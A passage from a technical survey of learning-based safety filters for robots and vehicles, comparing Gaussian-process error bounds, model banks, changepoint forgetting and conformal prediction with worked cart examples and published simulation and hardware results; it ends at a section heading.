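Castañeda and colleagues take theirs from a theorem of 2010:

β = √(2η² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ))

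where η is the norm bound, κ the information gain and N the number of readings. Capone and colleagues use a newer one, which for a single unknown function is

β = B + σₙ√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where B is the norm bound and γ the information gain. (When the state has n components, they replace ln(1/δ) with ln(n/δ), which changes little.)

The information gain is the most that N readings, taken at any positions, could narrow down the unknown function. It equals the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²). On the cart, the first reading contributes 1.6, and a second at the same position adds only 0.3. Because the information in readings overlaps like this, the gain grows more slowly than N for most common kernels.

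With a norm bound of 1, an information gain of 5, 100 readings, a failure probability of 0.05 and noise of 0.1, the older formula gives a β of about 810 and the newer one gives about 1.4.

Where the cart's standard deviation is 0.10, the older formula gives a margin of about 80 and the newer one gives 0.14. The norm bound already limits d to 0.5, so a designer who uses the older formula would do better to ignore the data. With β = 810, reducing the margin to 0.14 would take more than 300,000 readings at the same position, and β would grow as the cart collected them.

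Both formulas are correct upper bounds, but the 300 and the cubed logarithm in the older one are by-products of its proof. In the newer formula, B covers what the function could do between readings, and the rest covers the noise. In practice, the older theorem guarantees safety only at margins where almost no filter would be feasible. Someone who cites it and then runs the filter with a β of 2 or 3 is not covered by its guarantee, though the newer one may apply if the norm bound is right.

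Gutierrez and Hoagg use a third formula, for noise that never exceeds a known limit ρ:

β = √(b² − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y + N)

With a norm bound b of 1 and 100 readings, this is at most about 10. It is looser than 1.4, but it holds with certainty and does not require the information gain.

*Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) avoids the norm bound by assuming instead that the unknown functions are random draws from the Gaussian process and have known Lipschitz constants. This assumption is no milder, because a random draw from a process with this kernel almost always has an infinite kernel norm. For speeds spanning 20 m/s and distances spanning 100 m, the paper's formula gives a multiplier of about 18 with the settings of its cruise-control example.

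### The barrier test becomes a cone program

The filter guards against the worst value inside the interval. Castañeda and colleagues apply the Gaussian process directly to the error in the modelled dh/dt, which is a single number however many components the state has. With μ and σ now describing that error, the test is

modelled dh/dt + μ(x, u) − βσ(x, u) ≥ −αh.

For the cart, with α = 1, this becomes

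u ≤ (1 − x) − μ(x) − βσ(x).

With the single reading from the table and β = 1.4, the filter allows a speed of 0.07 when the cart is at 0.5 and commands it to back up at a speed of 0.2 when it is at 0.6. If d is about 0.3 along this stretch, the cart comes to rest near 0.63, well short of the line, and stays there until it takes another reading.

In this example μ and σ do not depend on the command u, so the filter is still a quadratic program. Gutierrez and Hoagg ensure this by assuming that the designer knows exactly how commands affect the system. Often the designer doesn't know this, and the error has the form a(x) + b(x)u. Castañeda and colleagues choose a kernel that builds in this form, which makes the estimate linear in u and the variance quadratic in u.

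Suppose the cart's motor has an uncertain strength g, so that dx/dt = gu + d. If the errors in g and d are independent, the margin is

β√(σ_d² + σ_g²u²),

which is β times the length of the vector (σ_d, σ_g u). The test now requires a linear function of u to be at least as large as a length. Mathematicians call this a second-order cone constraint, after the shape of the region it allows, and an optimizer with such constraints solves a second-order cone program. That takes more computation than a quadratic program, but Castañeda and colleagues report that it still runs in real time.

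Feasibility changes more. The cart can always pass the test by backing up hard enough if the motor is known and there is no speed limit, but uncertainty about the motor makes the margin grow with the command. If the estimate of g is 1 and βσ_g is 0.5, a command of −1 contributes a retreat of at least 0.5. If βσ_g is 1.2, the interval for g includes negative values, so a backward command might drive the cart forward. A harder command then makes the worst case worse, so no command passes near the line.

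### Taking measurements before the filter runs out of safe commands

Castañeda and colleagues check for this situation ahead of time. Let w be the vector of estimated effects of each command on dh/dt, and let Σ̄ be the matrix of variances and covariances of those effects. The filter is certain to be feasible if the matrix

β²Σ̄ − wwᵀ

has a negative eigenvalue. They call the smallest eigenvalue λ†. Its eigenvector is the direction in which commands raise h by more than the uncertainty could take away. With one command the condition is simply βσ_g < |w|.

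Normal operation does not keep λ† negative. A car far behind the next one uses its engine to reach cruising speed and learns little about what hard braking does. When it later closes in, the uncertainty about braking may be so large that no braking command passes the test. The algorithm is meant to prevent this. At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It computes λ† at the current state from the data so far.
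2. If λ† is below a threshold slightly under zero, it sends the filter's ordinary command.
3. Otherwise it sends a command along the safe direction, which for the car means braking, even on an open road. It measures the response and adds it to the data.
4. At fixed intervals it also adds an ordinary measurement, to improve performance.

The measurement in the third step reduces the uncertainty in the one direction that safety depends on, which pushes λ† back below the threshold. Castañeda and colleagues prove that h then stays at zero or above with probability at least 1 − δ for as long as the equation of motion has a unique solution. The car can start without any data if the approximate model is good enough to make λ† negative at the start. Otherwise, the designer must supply a few measurements. The command must also affect h directly.

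In their simulation, a car starts at 20 m/s, 100 metres behind another that drives at a constant 14 m/s. The following car has a target speed of 24 m/s and must keep a gap of 1.8 seconds, but its model has the wrong mass and rolling resistance. An ordinary filter with this model lets h go below zero. A Gaussian-process filter that measures only at fixed intervals also fails, because λ† soon turns positive and the filter is infeasible by the time the car needs it. The full algorithm keeps the gap, but the car occasionally brakes as a test with nothing near it. Supplying informative data beforehand eliminated this test braking.

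The third step of the proof is weak. It lets the test command be as large as necessary, because a larger command reveals more about its effect, but real brakes have a limit. Lederer and colleagues make this objection to earlier event-triggered methods, which take a measurement when some quantity crosses a threshold. They add that those methods don't rule out infinitely many measurements in a finite time, which no computer could carry out.

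### The barrier function must also be valid for the true machine

A Gaussian process can estimate how fast h changes, but it can't make h a valid control barrier function. Castañeda and colleagues design h with the approximate model and separately assume that it is also a control barrier function for the true system, so that some command always passes the true test. They describe this assumption as standard in the literature and say that a large class of systems can satisfy it if the designer knows enough about how the commands act.

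For the car, the assumption holds if braking force is unlimited, since a large enough force will slow any mass. It can fail if the force is limited. On the edge of the safe set, a car at 24 m/s behind one at 14 m/s has to slow down by at least 10/1.8, or about 5.6 m/s². Ignoring drag, this takes 9,200 newtons for a car of 1,650 kg and 13,900 newtons for one of 2,500 kg. If the brakes deliver at most 10,000 newtons, h is valid at that speed for the lighter car and invalid for the heavier one. Even if the filter learned the heavier car's mass perfectly, no available command would satisfy its safety condition.

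*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the main challenge is finding a function that is valid under such limits. In simulations from *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), a filter written for a simple model that the vehicle did not obey was unsafe in 29 to 35% of episodes. That filter had both the wrong barrier and the wrong dynamics, so the figure doesn't show how much each fault contributed. The paper's method uses neural networks to learn the barrier function along with the dynamics. When it filtered a planner's commands, the vehicle was unsafe in none of 200 new layouts, compared with 12 for the planner alone.

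### What to do when no command passes

In earlier work, *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics*, Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues (2019) jointly learn how the system moves without a command and how commands affect it, as Castañeda and colleagues do, and require the barrier condition to hold with high probability. They also compute how long the current command will remain safe, so the controller can wait that long before computing another. They extend the test to cases where the command affects only a higher derivative of h, which Castañeda and colleagues leave to future work. The filter is feasible only if some command passes the test, and Castañeda and colleagues point out that later work by Dhiman and co-authors, with a similar filter, does not show when such a command exists.

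Lederer and colleagues guarantee one for a narrower class of machines, with a single command and a known linear part:

dx/dt = Ax + b(f(x) + g(x)u)

They estimate f and g separately, so the margin contains a term proportional to |u| instead of the square root above. Their feasibility condition is that the estimate of g exceeds its error bound. The sign of the command's effect is then certain, so they can replace |u| with u or −u, which makes the test linear again. An ordinary quadratic program can then enforce it.

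The barrier function h has to be valid only for the linear part, with f = 0 and g = 1, and g must have a known positive lower limit. Such an h is much easier to find than one that is valid for an unknown nonlinear system, although any limit on the commands must still be loose enough.

A measurement taken with a zero command contains no information about g. When the condition is close to failing, the controller therefore enlarges the command in the safe direction to a finite size that the designer computes beforehand. The paper also proves a minimum time between measurements. The finite size and the minimum time answer the two objections to the earlier methods.

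In their version of the cruise-control task, the car took 116 measurements, almost all in the first 13 seconds, and settled close to the minimum gap of 25.2 metres. With measurements at fixed intervals and no enlarged commands, the filter became infeasible after about 6 seconds and the car broke the limit.

A real controller also holds each command for a short time, so the filter needs extra margin for what happens before the next one. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, this margin kept the car from reaching its target speed even on an open road, but with a step of 0.0001 seconds it had almost no effect.

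The paper's guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ between one measurement and the next, so over N measurements the guaranteed probability drops to 1 − Nδ. With the paper's δ of 0.01 and 116 measurements, this is below zero, so nothing is guaranteed for the whole run. A smaller δ fixes this and raises the multiplier only slightly, because β depends on δ only through a logarithm. Setting δ to 0.0001 gives a guarantee of nearly 99% for the whole run and raises the multiplier from about 18 to about 19.

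Capone and colleagues let the filter become infeasible, and their controller then explores. For each command, the interval gives a lowest and a highest plausible dh/dt. As long as at least one command's lowest value passes the test by a small margin, the filter works as usual. When none does, the controller applies the command with the highest plausible value, measures the result and updates the model. Either that command protects the machine, or the measurement narrows the interval and a different command has the highest plausible value next time. Algorithms for bandit problems, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them, use the same rule.

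The proof assumes that h is valid for the true system with a margin ε, meaning that at every state some command achieves dh/dt ≥ −αh + ε. It then bounds the number of measurements the controller can need before the filter is feasible again. If the measurements come fast enough, the filter becomes feasible before the machine can reach the edge of the safe set.

The required measurement rate is high. For the cart with ε = 0.1, noise of 0.1 and a top speed of 1, and with the β of 1.4 and information gain of 5 from above, the theorem allows for about 7,000 measurements. They must therefore be at most about 14 microseconds apart. The true requirement is stricter, because the information gain rises with the number of measurements.

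The example runs by Capone and colleagues use an interval of 10 microseconds. In cruise control with no prior model, the filter was often infeasible for the first 6 seconds, but the car stayed safe throughout. A simulated quadrotor recovered a feasible filter after about 2 seconds and then hovered. Its thrust could produce an acceleration of up to 15,000, about 1,500 times gravity if the unit is metres per second squared, so the run is weak evidence about a quadrotor with ordinary motors. They also ran 100 simulations from different starting points at a range of measurement rates. At low rates the method sometimes failed, though less often than exploring with random commands.

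### When the intervals are too narrow

All these guarantees require the interval to contain the true value, and work from 2026 shows how easily it can fail to. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, learn the difference between a machine and its linear model. They define the safe set with a Lyapunov function (an energy-like quantity that the controller must keep decreasing) instead of a barrier function. The error bound enters their test in the same way.

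In a test system whose unknown part was the square of one state variable, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value at 34% of the test points with the squared exponential kernel. The root-mean-square error was 0.23, more than five times the average standard deviation of 0.04. The Matérn 5/2 kernel, which suits rougher functions, raised the coverage to 74.5%, and a quadratic kernel, which matches the true function, raised it to 100%. The designer of a real machine doesn't know the form of the true function, so can't choose a kernel to match it.

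In a separate exploration run on the same system, coverage was 37% for the first three rounds and 100% from the fourth, by which time the model had 1,000 data points. The system broke no limit in any of the twelve rounds, even though the intervals missed the true value at most test points in the first three. This may be because it stayed near its data or because the test was conservative in other ways. So a simulation without violations is weak evidence that the intervals are right. Tonini and colleagues suggest checking coverage on held-out data and enlarging the standard deviation until coverage reaches 95%.

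More data also takes more computing time, which for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, or with the square if the computer updates the previous result. In a simulated process with three water tanks, Tonini and colleagues found that an exact model with 200 readings took 66.5 seconds to produce a result, while the controller had to act every second. An approximation built on 20 to 40 representative points took about 0.03 seconds, with errors roughly 10% larger. Gutierrez and Hoagg instead keep the number of readings fixed. When a new one arrives, their method drops an old one that largely duplicates the others.

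*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a backup controller, as Daş and colleagues do, and a set of states in which that controller is known to be safe. Before each action of a learning controller, a Gaussian process predicts whether the backup could still return the system to that set. If not, the backup takes over. At the end of training, the system was safe in every test run on all ten simulated tasks. Early in training, it broke limits because the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated. On the hardest task, a hopping robot with 11 observed variables, the backup took over at every step, and the robot received the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward.

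## The view that the dynamics will change: model banks, forgetting and recalibrated error bounds

A drone suddenly becomes lighter when it drops its parcel, and it can meet wind from a new direction when it flies out from behind a building. Measurements from before the change are then misleading, but the filters in the last two sections keep using them. Set-membership estimation never readmits a value it has excluded. A Gaussian process averages old readings with new ones, and its standard deviation shrinks with every reading, even when the readings disagree.

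Suppose the cart stands at position 0.5 and takes 100 readings of d = 0, with the same kernel and noise as before. Then d jumps to 0.3. After ten new readings, the Gaussian process estimates d at 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With β = 1.4 the margin is about 0.013, but the true error is 20 times as large. A filter that used only the last ten readings would estimate d at 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

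Even when the dynamics don't change, forgetting old data leaves fewer readings to learn from. Several models may fit a few noisy readings about equally well, and the best-fitting model may not be the one that matters for safety. Some designers therefore keep several models in use at once.

### A bank of models, scored on the last few steps

AL-Sunni and colleagues call their filter a look-back adaptive control barrier function. Control engineers have switched between ready-made models since at least the 1990s, and this filter applies the barrier test to whichever models recent data support. It works as follows:

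1. Before the run, the designer fills a bank with candidate models. Each is a complete set of values for the unknown quantities, such as wind, drag and payload.
2. At every control step, the computer gives the previous state and command to every model and compares the predicted state with the measured one.
3. It adds up each model's squared errors over the last W steps. This sum is the model's score, and errors older than W steps no longer count.
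4. It retains every model whose score is within a tolerance η of the lowest score.
5. It sends the command nearest to the proposed one that passes the barrier test under every retained model.

The filter works in discrete time steps, so the basic test requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − α) times h now, with α between 0 and 1.

The filter uses only the best-fitting model when η = 0 and guards against every model in the bank when η is very large, like a filter with fixed worst-case bounds. The method only requires simulating each model, so the unknown quantities can enter the equations in any way. For example, a tyre's friction enters a standard tyre formula nonlinearly, so adaptive filters that need unknown constants to appear as multipliers can't handle it.

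For the cart, let the bank hold the values of d from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, with a window of five noise-free readings. We score each value by its squared distance from the readings. After a long calm, d jumps from 0 to 0.3:

| New readings in the window | Best-fitting d | Tolerance needed to retain 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
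| 4 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The best-fitting value is too low until the fifth new reading. A tolerance of 0.45 would have retained 0.3 throughout. But during the calm it would also have retained every value from −0.3 to 0.3, so the cart would have stopped at 0.7, as it would with a fixed margin of 0.3.

### What the proof assumes

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that h stays at zero or above if several conditions hold at every step. The main one is that some retained model never predicts a higher barrier value than the real machine would produce. For the cart, any model whose d is at least the true d meets this condition, so the bank does not have to contain the true value.

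The best-fitting model may fail this condition. If the true d is 0.33, the best fit in the cart's bank is 0.3, and a filter with η = 0 lets the cart settle at 1.03. Retaining the pessimistic neighbour, 0.4, takes a tolerance of 0.02. Calculating that tolerance requires the true d, which is unknown while the filter runs. AL-Sunni and colleagues choose the tolerance by experiment.

The pessimistic model must also be pessimistic for every available command, which is harder when the command's effect is uncertain. Suppose the cart's motor has a true strength of 1, a candidate model uses 0.9, and commands range from −1 to 1. That model is pessimistic for every command only if it overestimates d by at least 0.1.

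The filter must also be feasible, meaning that at least one command passes the test under every retained model. Adding a model can shrink the set of such commands but cannot enlarge it.

The remaining condition applies when the designer has to test a combination of h and its rates of change. The theorem assumes that no regime change suddenly makes this combination negative. Suppose the cart's motor sets its acceleration, and the track is a conveyor belt that adds a speed d. With α = 1 in the continuous-time form, the combination is (1 − x) − (v + d), where v is the cart's speed relative to the belt, and it must stay at zero or above. At x = 0.9 and v = 0.05, with the belt still, it is 0.05. If the belt suddenly starts moving at 0.3, it drops to −0.25 before the motor can respond.

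### The simulated descent through five gates

In the main simulation, a drone descends through five gates, each a pair of obstacles 0.84 metres apart. The sideways wind reverses at three fixed heights, and an unknown payload adds 30% to the drone's mass. The controller steers straight for the goal, so only the filter keeps the drone away from the obstacles. The drone normally passes each height only once, so forgetting the earlier wind does no harm.

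The bank held 11,341 combinations of wind, drag and payload, and none matched the true values exactly. The window was five steps, or 0.1 seconds. AL-Sunni and colleagues ran every filter from the same 26 random starting points:

| Filter | Never hit an obstacle | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back filter (η = 0, 0.01 or 0.05) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive filter | 88% | 100% | 88% |
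| L1 adaptive filter | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust filter with fixed bounds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The robust adaptive filter belongs to the same family as the one by Lopez and colleagues, and its margin shrinks as data arrive. With this filter, the vehicle flew wide of the obstacles, and the proposed commands were changed about nine times as much as with the look-back filter, measured by the sum of squared changes. The L1 filter and the disturbance observer both estimate the unknown force continuously and smooth the estimate with a low-pass filter.

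The comparison does not show that short memory alone explains the look-back filter's advantage. The other three adaptive methods all represented the unknown part of the dynamics as an added force. A payload also weakens the effect of every thrust command, and only the look-back filter's bank of models included that effect. A separate test of bank sizes suggests that including it mattered a great deal. Prediction errors stayed large with a bank of five models, fell when the payload was added, and changed little further when the other unknowns were added.

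The fallback rule also contributed to the collisions. The competing adaptive methods collided in 21 runs, and each time their filter had first become infeasible near an obstacle and passed the controller's command through unfiltered. A backup controller like the one Daş and colleagues use might have prevented some of these collisions.

The robust filter is not a close match either, because it applied its worst-case bounds only to the test on total thrust. A fairer comparison would have been the look-back filter with its whole bank of models retained. At 0.05, the largest tolerance in the published results, the look-back filter kept only tens of models at a time.

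Raising the tolerance η did add clearance. On a larger set of randomly shifted courses, the median closest approach to an obstacle was 16.7 cm with η = 0, 21.0 cm with 0.01 and 26.7 cm with 0.05. A filter given the true dynamics came within 15.2 cm.

A model bank grows quickly with the number of unknowns. The simulated drone has five, so doubling the number of values for each would multiply the bank by 32, to about 363,000 models. A laptop processor took 6.9 milliseconds to update 78,125 models. At the same rate, it would need about 32 milliseconds for the larger bank, but the controller has only 20 milliseconds per step.

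### Flights and laps with real machines

AL-Sunni and colleagues tested the look-back filter on a small quadrotor, using a bank of 250,000 values for the horizontal force, a window of three steps and η = 0. The filter kept h at zero or above in all eight flights past an obstacle in wind from a fan, where the fixed model had failed in six. With the filter, the quadrotor also hovered beside the obstacle for more than twice as long as it had before crashing with the fixed model.

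It also kept the drone safe while a mass swung below it on a rope, which the experimenters then cut in flight. They could not repeat the cut with the fixed model because the drone had already broken the limit with the mass attached.

Another experiment used the best-fitting model from a bank of 10,000 tyre models in a predictive controller for a small race car. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. With a fixed model, the car left the track and crashed on both types of tyre.

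These trials show that the method runs fast enough on real machines and beats a fixed model. They provide less evidence about sudden changes. Each run of the car used one set of tyres, and the fan blew steadily, so cutting the rope was the only clear regime change. None of the hardware trials compared the method with another adaptive one.

### Forgetting only when a change seems likely

A fixed window discards data at the same rate whether or not the dynamics have changed. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead makes forgetting depend on the evidence for a change.

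One method trains a neural network on earlier data to turn the state and command into a short list of features. During the run, it keeps the network fixed and uses Bayesian linear regression to update only the weights that turn the features into a prediction of the nominal model's error. The regression gives an estimate and a variance for each weight.

At each step the computer compares two explanations of the new measurement. If nothing has changed, the old evidence keeps its full weight. If something has, the computer divides the old variances by β², where β is between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the multiplier in Gaussian-process bounds). A β of 0.5 doubles the standard deviations.

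For the cart, suppose the estimate of d is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, readings have noise of 0.05, β is 0.1, and the designer assigns a prior probability of 1% to a change at each step. A single reading of 0.3 raises the probability of a change above 99.9%, but a reading of 0.1 raises it only to 1.3%. The method keeps several of the most likely histories, each with its own estimate, and averages their predictions, so it does not have to decide immediately whether a change occurred.

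Yadav and colleagues flew a quadrotor in a figure of eight with a swinging payload that it released during the flight. In the hardest setting, with a 175-gram payload at 2.5 metres per second, the root-mean-square tracking error was 0.120 metres with changepoint detection, 0.135 metres without it and 0.269 metres with a fixed model. Most of the improvement over the fixed model therefore came from ordinary online learning.

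The controller in these flights had no barrier function. The accompanying theorem bounds regret, the extra squared prediction error summed over the run, compared with the best set of models chosen in hindsight. The bound grows with the logarithm of the run's length and in proportion to the number of changes. A safety filter needs a bound on the prediction error at each moment, and a small total still allows a large error just after a change, when the machine may be next to an obstacle.

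### An error bound made from recent errors

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, learn the unknown part with a neural network during the run, so the designer needs neither a bank of models nor a list of functions. They train the network so that the sum of the nominal model and the network's output, integrated over time, reproduces the measured states, which means training does not require measured rates of change. In the basic setup, the controller runs 100 times a second, and a separate process updates the network twice a second.

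A network trained this way has no built-in error bound, so Pan and colleagues get one from conformal prediction, which uses the model's errors on data outside its training set. With 19 past errors, the 18th smallest is a 90% bound. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among all 20, it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than that bound.

This argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Changes in wind or payload violate this condition, so Pan and colleagues use the weighted method from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022). The latest error gets weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ slightly below 1. The next error, which is not yet known, gets weight 1, and the method treats it as infinitely large. The bound is the smallest value such that the errors at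 or below it carry at least the desired share of the total weight.

The barrier test then uses the network's prediction, with this bound as the margin.

### How long old data distort the bound

Pan and colleagues state that the weighted bound contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the allowed failure rate. The theorem they rely on gives less. Barber and colleagues prove that

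coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢDᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of past error i as a share of the total. The distance Dᵢ measures how much the probabilities of the whole list of errors would change if data point i and the new data point swapped places. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if somebody could always detect it. The sum is zero when the data are exchangeable, which Pan and colleagues themselves call too strong an assumption for their data.

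If independent data changed completely k samples ago, the sum can be as large as ρᵏ. Barber and colleagues use ρ = 0.99 in their simulations. With a target of 90%, that gives:

| Samples since the change | Largest loss of coverage | Coverage still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none |
| 100 | 37% | 53% |
| 200 | 13% | 77% |
| 300 | 5% | 85% |

After the dynamics change completely, it takes about 300 new samples for the old data to fall below 5% of the total weight. At 100 samples a second, this takes three seconds.

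A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old data faster, but it also gives more weight to the infinitely large error, whose share of the total is always above 1 − ρ. A 90% bound is therefore finite only if ρ is above 0.9, and a 99% bound only if ρ is above 0.99. With a target of 99%, data from before a change can still carry about 5% of the total weight 300 samples later, which lowers the guarantee to about 94%. With a target of 99.9%, that data can take about 3,000 samples, or 30 seconds, to fall to the same weight.

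The method suits gradual drift better. If the data distribution moves by at most ε per sample, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 2% for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99.

Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 samples with two abrupt changes and a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 83.5% without weights and 88.4% with weights that favored recent data. It rose to 90.6% when the prediction model also gave recent data more weight. These are averages over the whole run, so coverage may have been poor for a short period just after each change. Barber and colleagues say that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new data point that bears no resemblance to the old ones.

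Pan and colleagues limit how long old errors persist by emptying the list of past errors whenever a new network is ready. On their drone, the list also holds at most 120 errors, about one second of data, so errors from before a change are gone within about a second. Until then, the stated coverage is unproven.

Coverage at one control step is also a weaker guarantee than safety over a whole flight. Pan and colleagues use 60% coverage in simulation, so the error bound may be wrong at 40 of every 100 control steps. They nevertheless state that the controller is safe with probability at least 60%. That would follow if there were at least a 60% chance that every bound in a run held, but the conformal guarantee covers only one new data point at a time.

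### The Lipschitz version and the version that flew

Conformal prediction needs past errors in the unknown part, but the drone measures only its state. Pan and colleagues offer two ways around this. One estimates the unknown part from the change in state between two samples, and the resulting bound is only as good as that estimate. The other bounds the error in the predicted state by a number q and then uses Lipschitz constants to limit the error in the unknown part:

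error ≤ (L_t l_t + L_h l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)q

Here L_t and L_h are the Lipschitz constants of the true unknown part and of the network, and l_t and l_h bound the speeds of the true and predicted states. The idea of the proof is that a large error can't vanish at once if everything changes at a limited rate, so it would last long enough to push the predicted state further from the measured one than q allows.

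If both Lipschitz constants for the cart are 0.5, both speed limits are 0.2 and q is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125. More data can reduce q, but with these constants the margin never falls below 0.1.

The proof also treats the unknown part of the dynamics as a function of the state alone. A hovering drone's state barely changes, so L_t l_t is close to zero even if the wind is changing. A sudden gust violates the assumption outright.

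In the simulations, a robot had to follow a circle that lay inside an obstacle, so the filter was always active. An unknown force pulled it toward the centre, pushed it away, or alternated smoothly between the two. On the drone, three fans blew across a figure-of-eight course with two obstacles. The table gives results for the alternating force with one obstacle and for the drone:

| Filter | Simulation: time in violation | Simulation: average distance | Drone: time in violation | Drone: average distance |
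|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0% | 1.59 m | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive | 42.5% | 0.28 m | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural, estimated errors | 0% | 0.36 m | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural, Lipschitz bound | 0% | 2.62 m | not flown | not flown |

The neural filter clearly outperformed the adaptive one, which assumed the force had constant parameters, although the force kept changing sign. In the simulation, the neural filter's coverage was 64%, close to the 60% target, but it was too low for roughly the first ten seconds. Pan and colleagues chose 60% because a higher target made the robot too cautious at the start.

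The Lipschitz version has the stronger proof, but it kept the robot even further from the obstacle than the robust filter that learned no model. All the useful results come from the version with estimated errors.

That version broke the limit on the real drone. The 0.38% in the table is about 0.6 seconds of a 150-second flight, for a network first trained on at least 2,400 samples. When training began after only 500 samples, the figure was 1.43%, or about two seconds. The robust filter was safer but stayed about ten centimetres further away on average.

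None of these tests included an abrupt change over time. The simulated force alternated smoothly, and the fans stayed in place, so the drone encountered similar wind at the same point on every lap.

### When the jump belongs to a place

A filter that forgets old data has to relearn a patch of ice on every lap. If the designer knows where the ice is, the filter can keep a separate model for it. *Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Switching Systems* (Aali and Liu, 2024) divides the states into known regions and fits a separate Gaussian process to the data from each.

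This also solves the problem with the kernel norm, because each piece on either side of a jump can have a finite norm even though the whole function does not. The designer still has to assume a norm bound for every region, and the multiplier β comes from the older formula, so the guaranteed margins are very large.

In their cruise-control simulation, a stretch of road halves the effect of the wheel force and raises the rolling resistance. The car came too close to the one ahead when the filter used a single Gaussian process fitted to both surfaces, and also when it used no learning. It kept a safe distance when the filter used separate models for the two surfaces.

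The car gathered its data in repeated runs, which ended whenever it became unsafe or the filter became infeasible. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real road the filter would need safely collected data from every surface before it could protect the car. The map must also stay correct. If rain makes the dry region slippery, the filter will keep using the dry-road model there, and the old readings will keep that model's standard deviation small.

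## Can the required smoothness bounds be known in advance?

Aali and Liu's filter, like most Gaussian-process filters, needs a bound on the kernel norm, and the proofs assume that bound is given. Research on safe Bayesian optimization, a neighbouring field that relies on the same confidence intervals, has examined most closely where the bound could come from.

Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a machine by trial and error without trying dangerous settings. An engineer might use it to find the best gains for a drone's controller when some gains would make the drone crash. Each trial returns a noisy score, and a setting is safe if its true score is at least a chosen minimum, which we take to be zero. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, dates from 2015 and starts from a few settings that the engineer already knows to be safe. It then repeats three steps:

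1. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and computes the interval μ ± βσ for every setting.
2. It marks a new setting as safe if the lower end of the interval at a setting already marked safe, minus a Lipschitz constant times the distance between the two, is still zero or above.
3. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best and those that might reveal more safe ones. It tries whichever has the widest interval.

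β has the same role in a barrier filter, which checks commands many times a second, as in SafeOpt, which checks one whole trial at a time. In both, a norm bound that is too low makes the interval too narrow.

### A rule of thumb in place of the formula

As far as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues could tell in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. With the older formulas the algorithm may never try anything new, but with a constant the guarantee no longer holds, as is also the case in a barrier filter. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, describe the same habit among control engineers. They note that the formula depends on usually unknown quantities, such as the norm, and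 that a careful heuristic choice of β works well in practice.

A user can't find the right constant by trial and error, because the failed trials would be the accidents the algorithm is meant to prevent.

To measure how often β = 2 fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a kernel norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the interval contained the whole function. On average, it did not for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. A spread that large means the interval failed almost every time for some functions and hardly ever for others. The readings also covered only a quarter of the range checked. Far from any reading, a function with a norm of 10 can be up to ten prior standard deviations from zero, but the interval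 with β = 2 extends only two.

They then ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10:

| How the algorithm judged safety | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Score reached, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
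| Valid formula, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz constant only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

With the norm bound of 2.5, the failure rate averaged across functions was below the 1% the user had asked for. But the theorem guarantees a rate of at most 1% for each function separately, and on one function more than 13% of runs were unsafe. An engineer with only one machine cannot rely on the average, because they do not know which kind of function the machine has.

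The table also shows why an engineer can't simply pick a very large bound. Doubling the correct value left more than two thirds of the runs unable to start, and an engineer can't judge which values count as very large for an unknown function.

Even a correct norm is correct for only one kernel. When the kernel's length scale was four times too long, 12.57% of runs were unsafe. (The paper gives 9.43% for the worst single function in that test. The worst can't be lower than the average, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

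These were random mathematical functions, so the percentages do not predict how often a real machine would fail. Engineers have reported good results on hardware with a constant β. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that such algorithms behave cautiously in practice but do not guarantee safety.

### Why engineering knowledge does not give the norm

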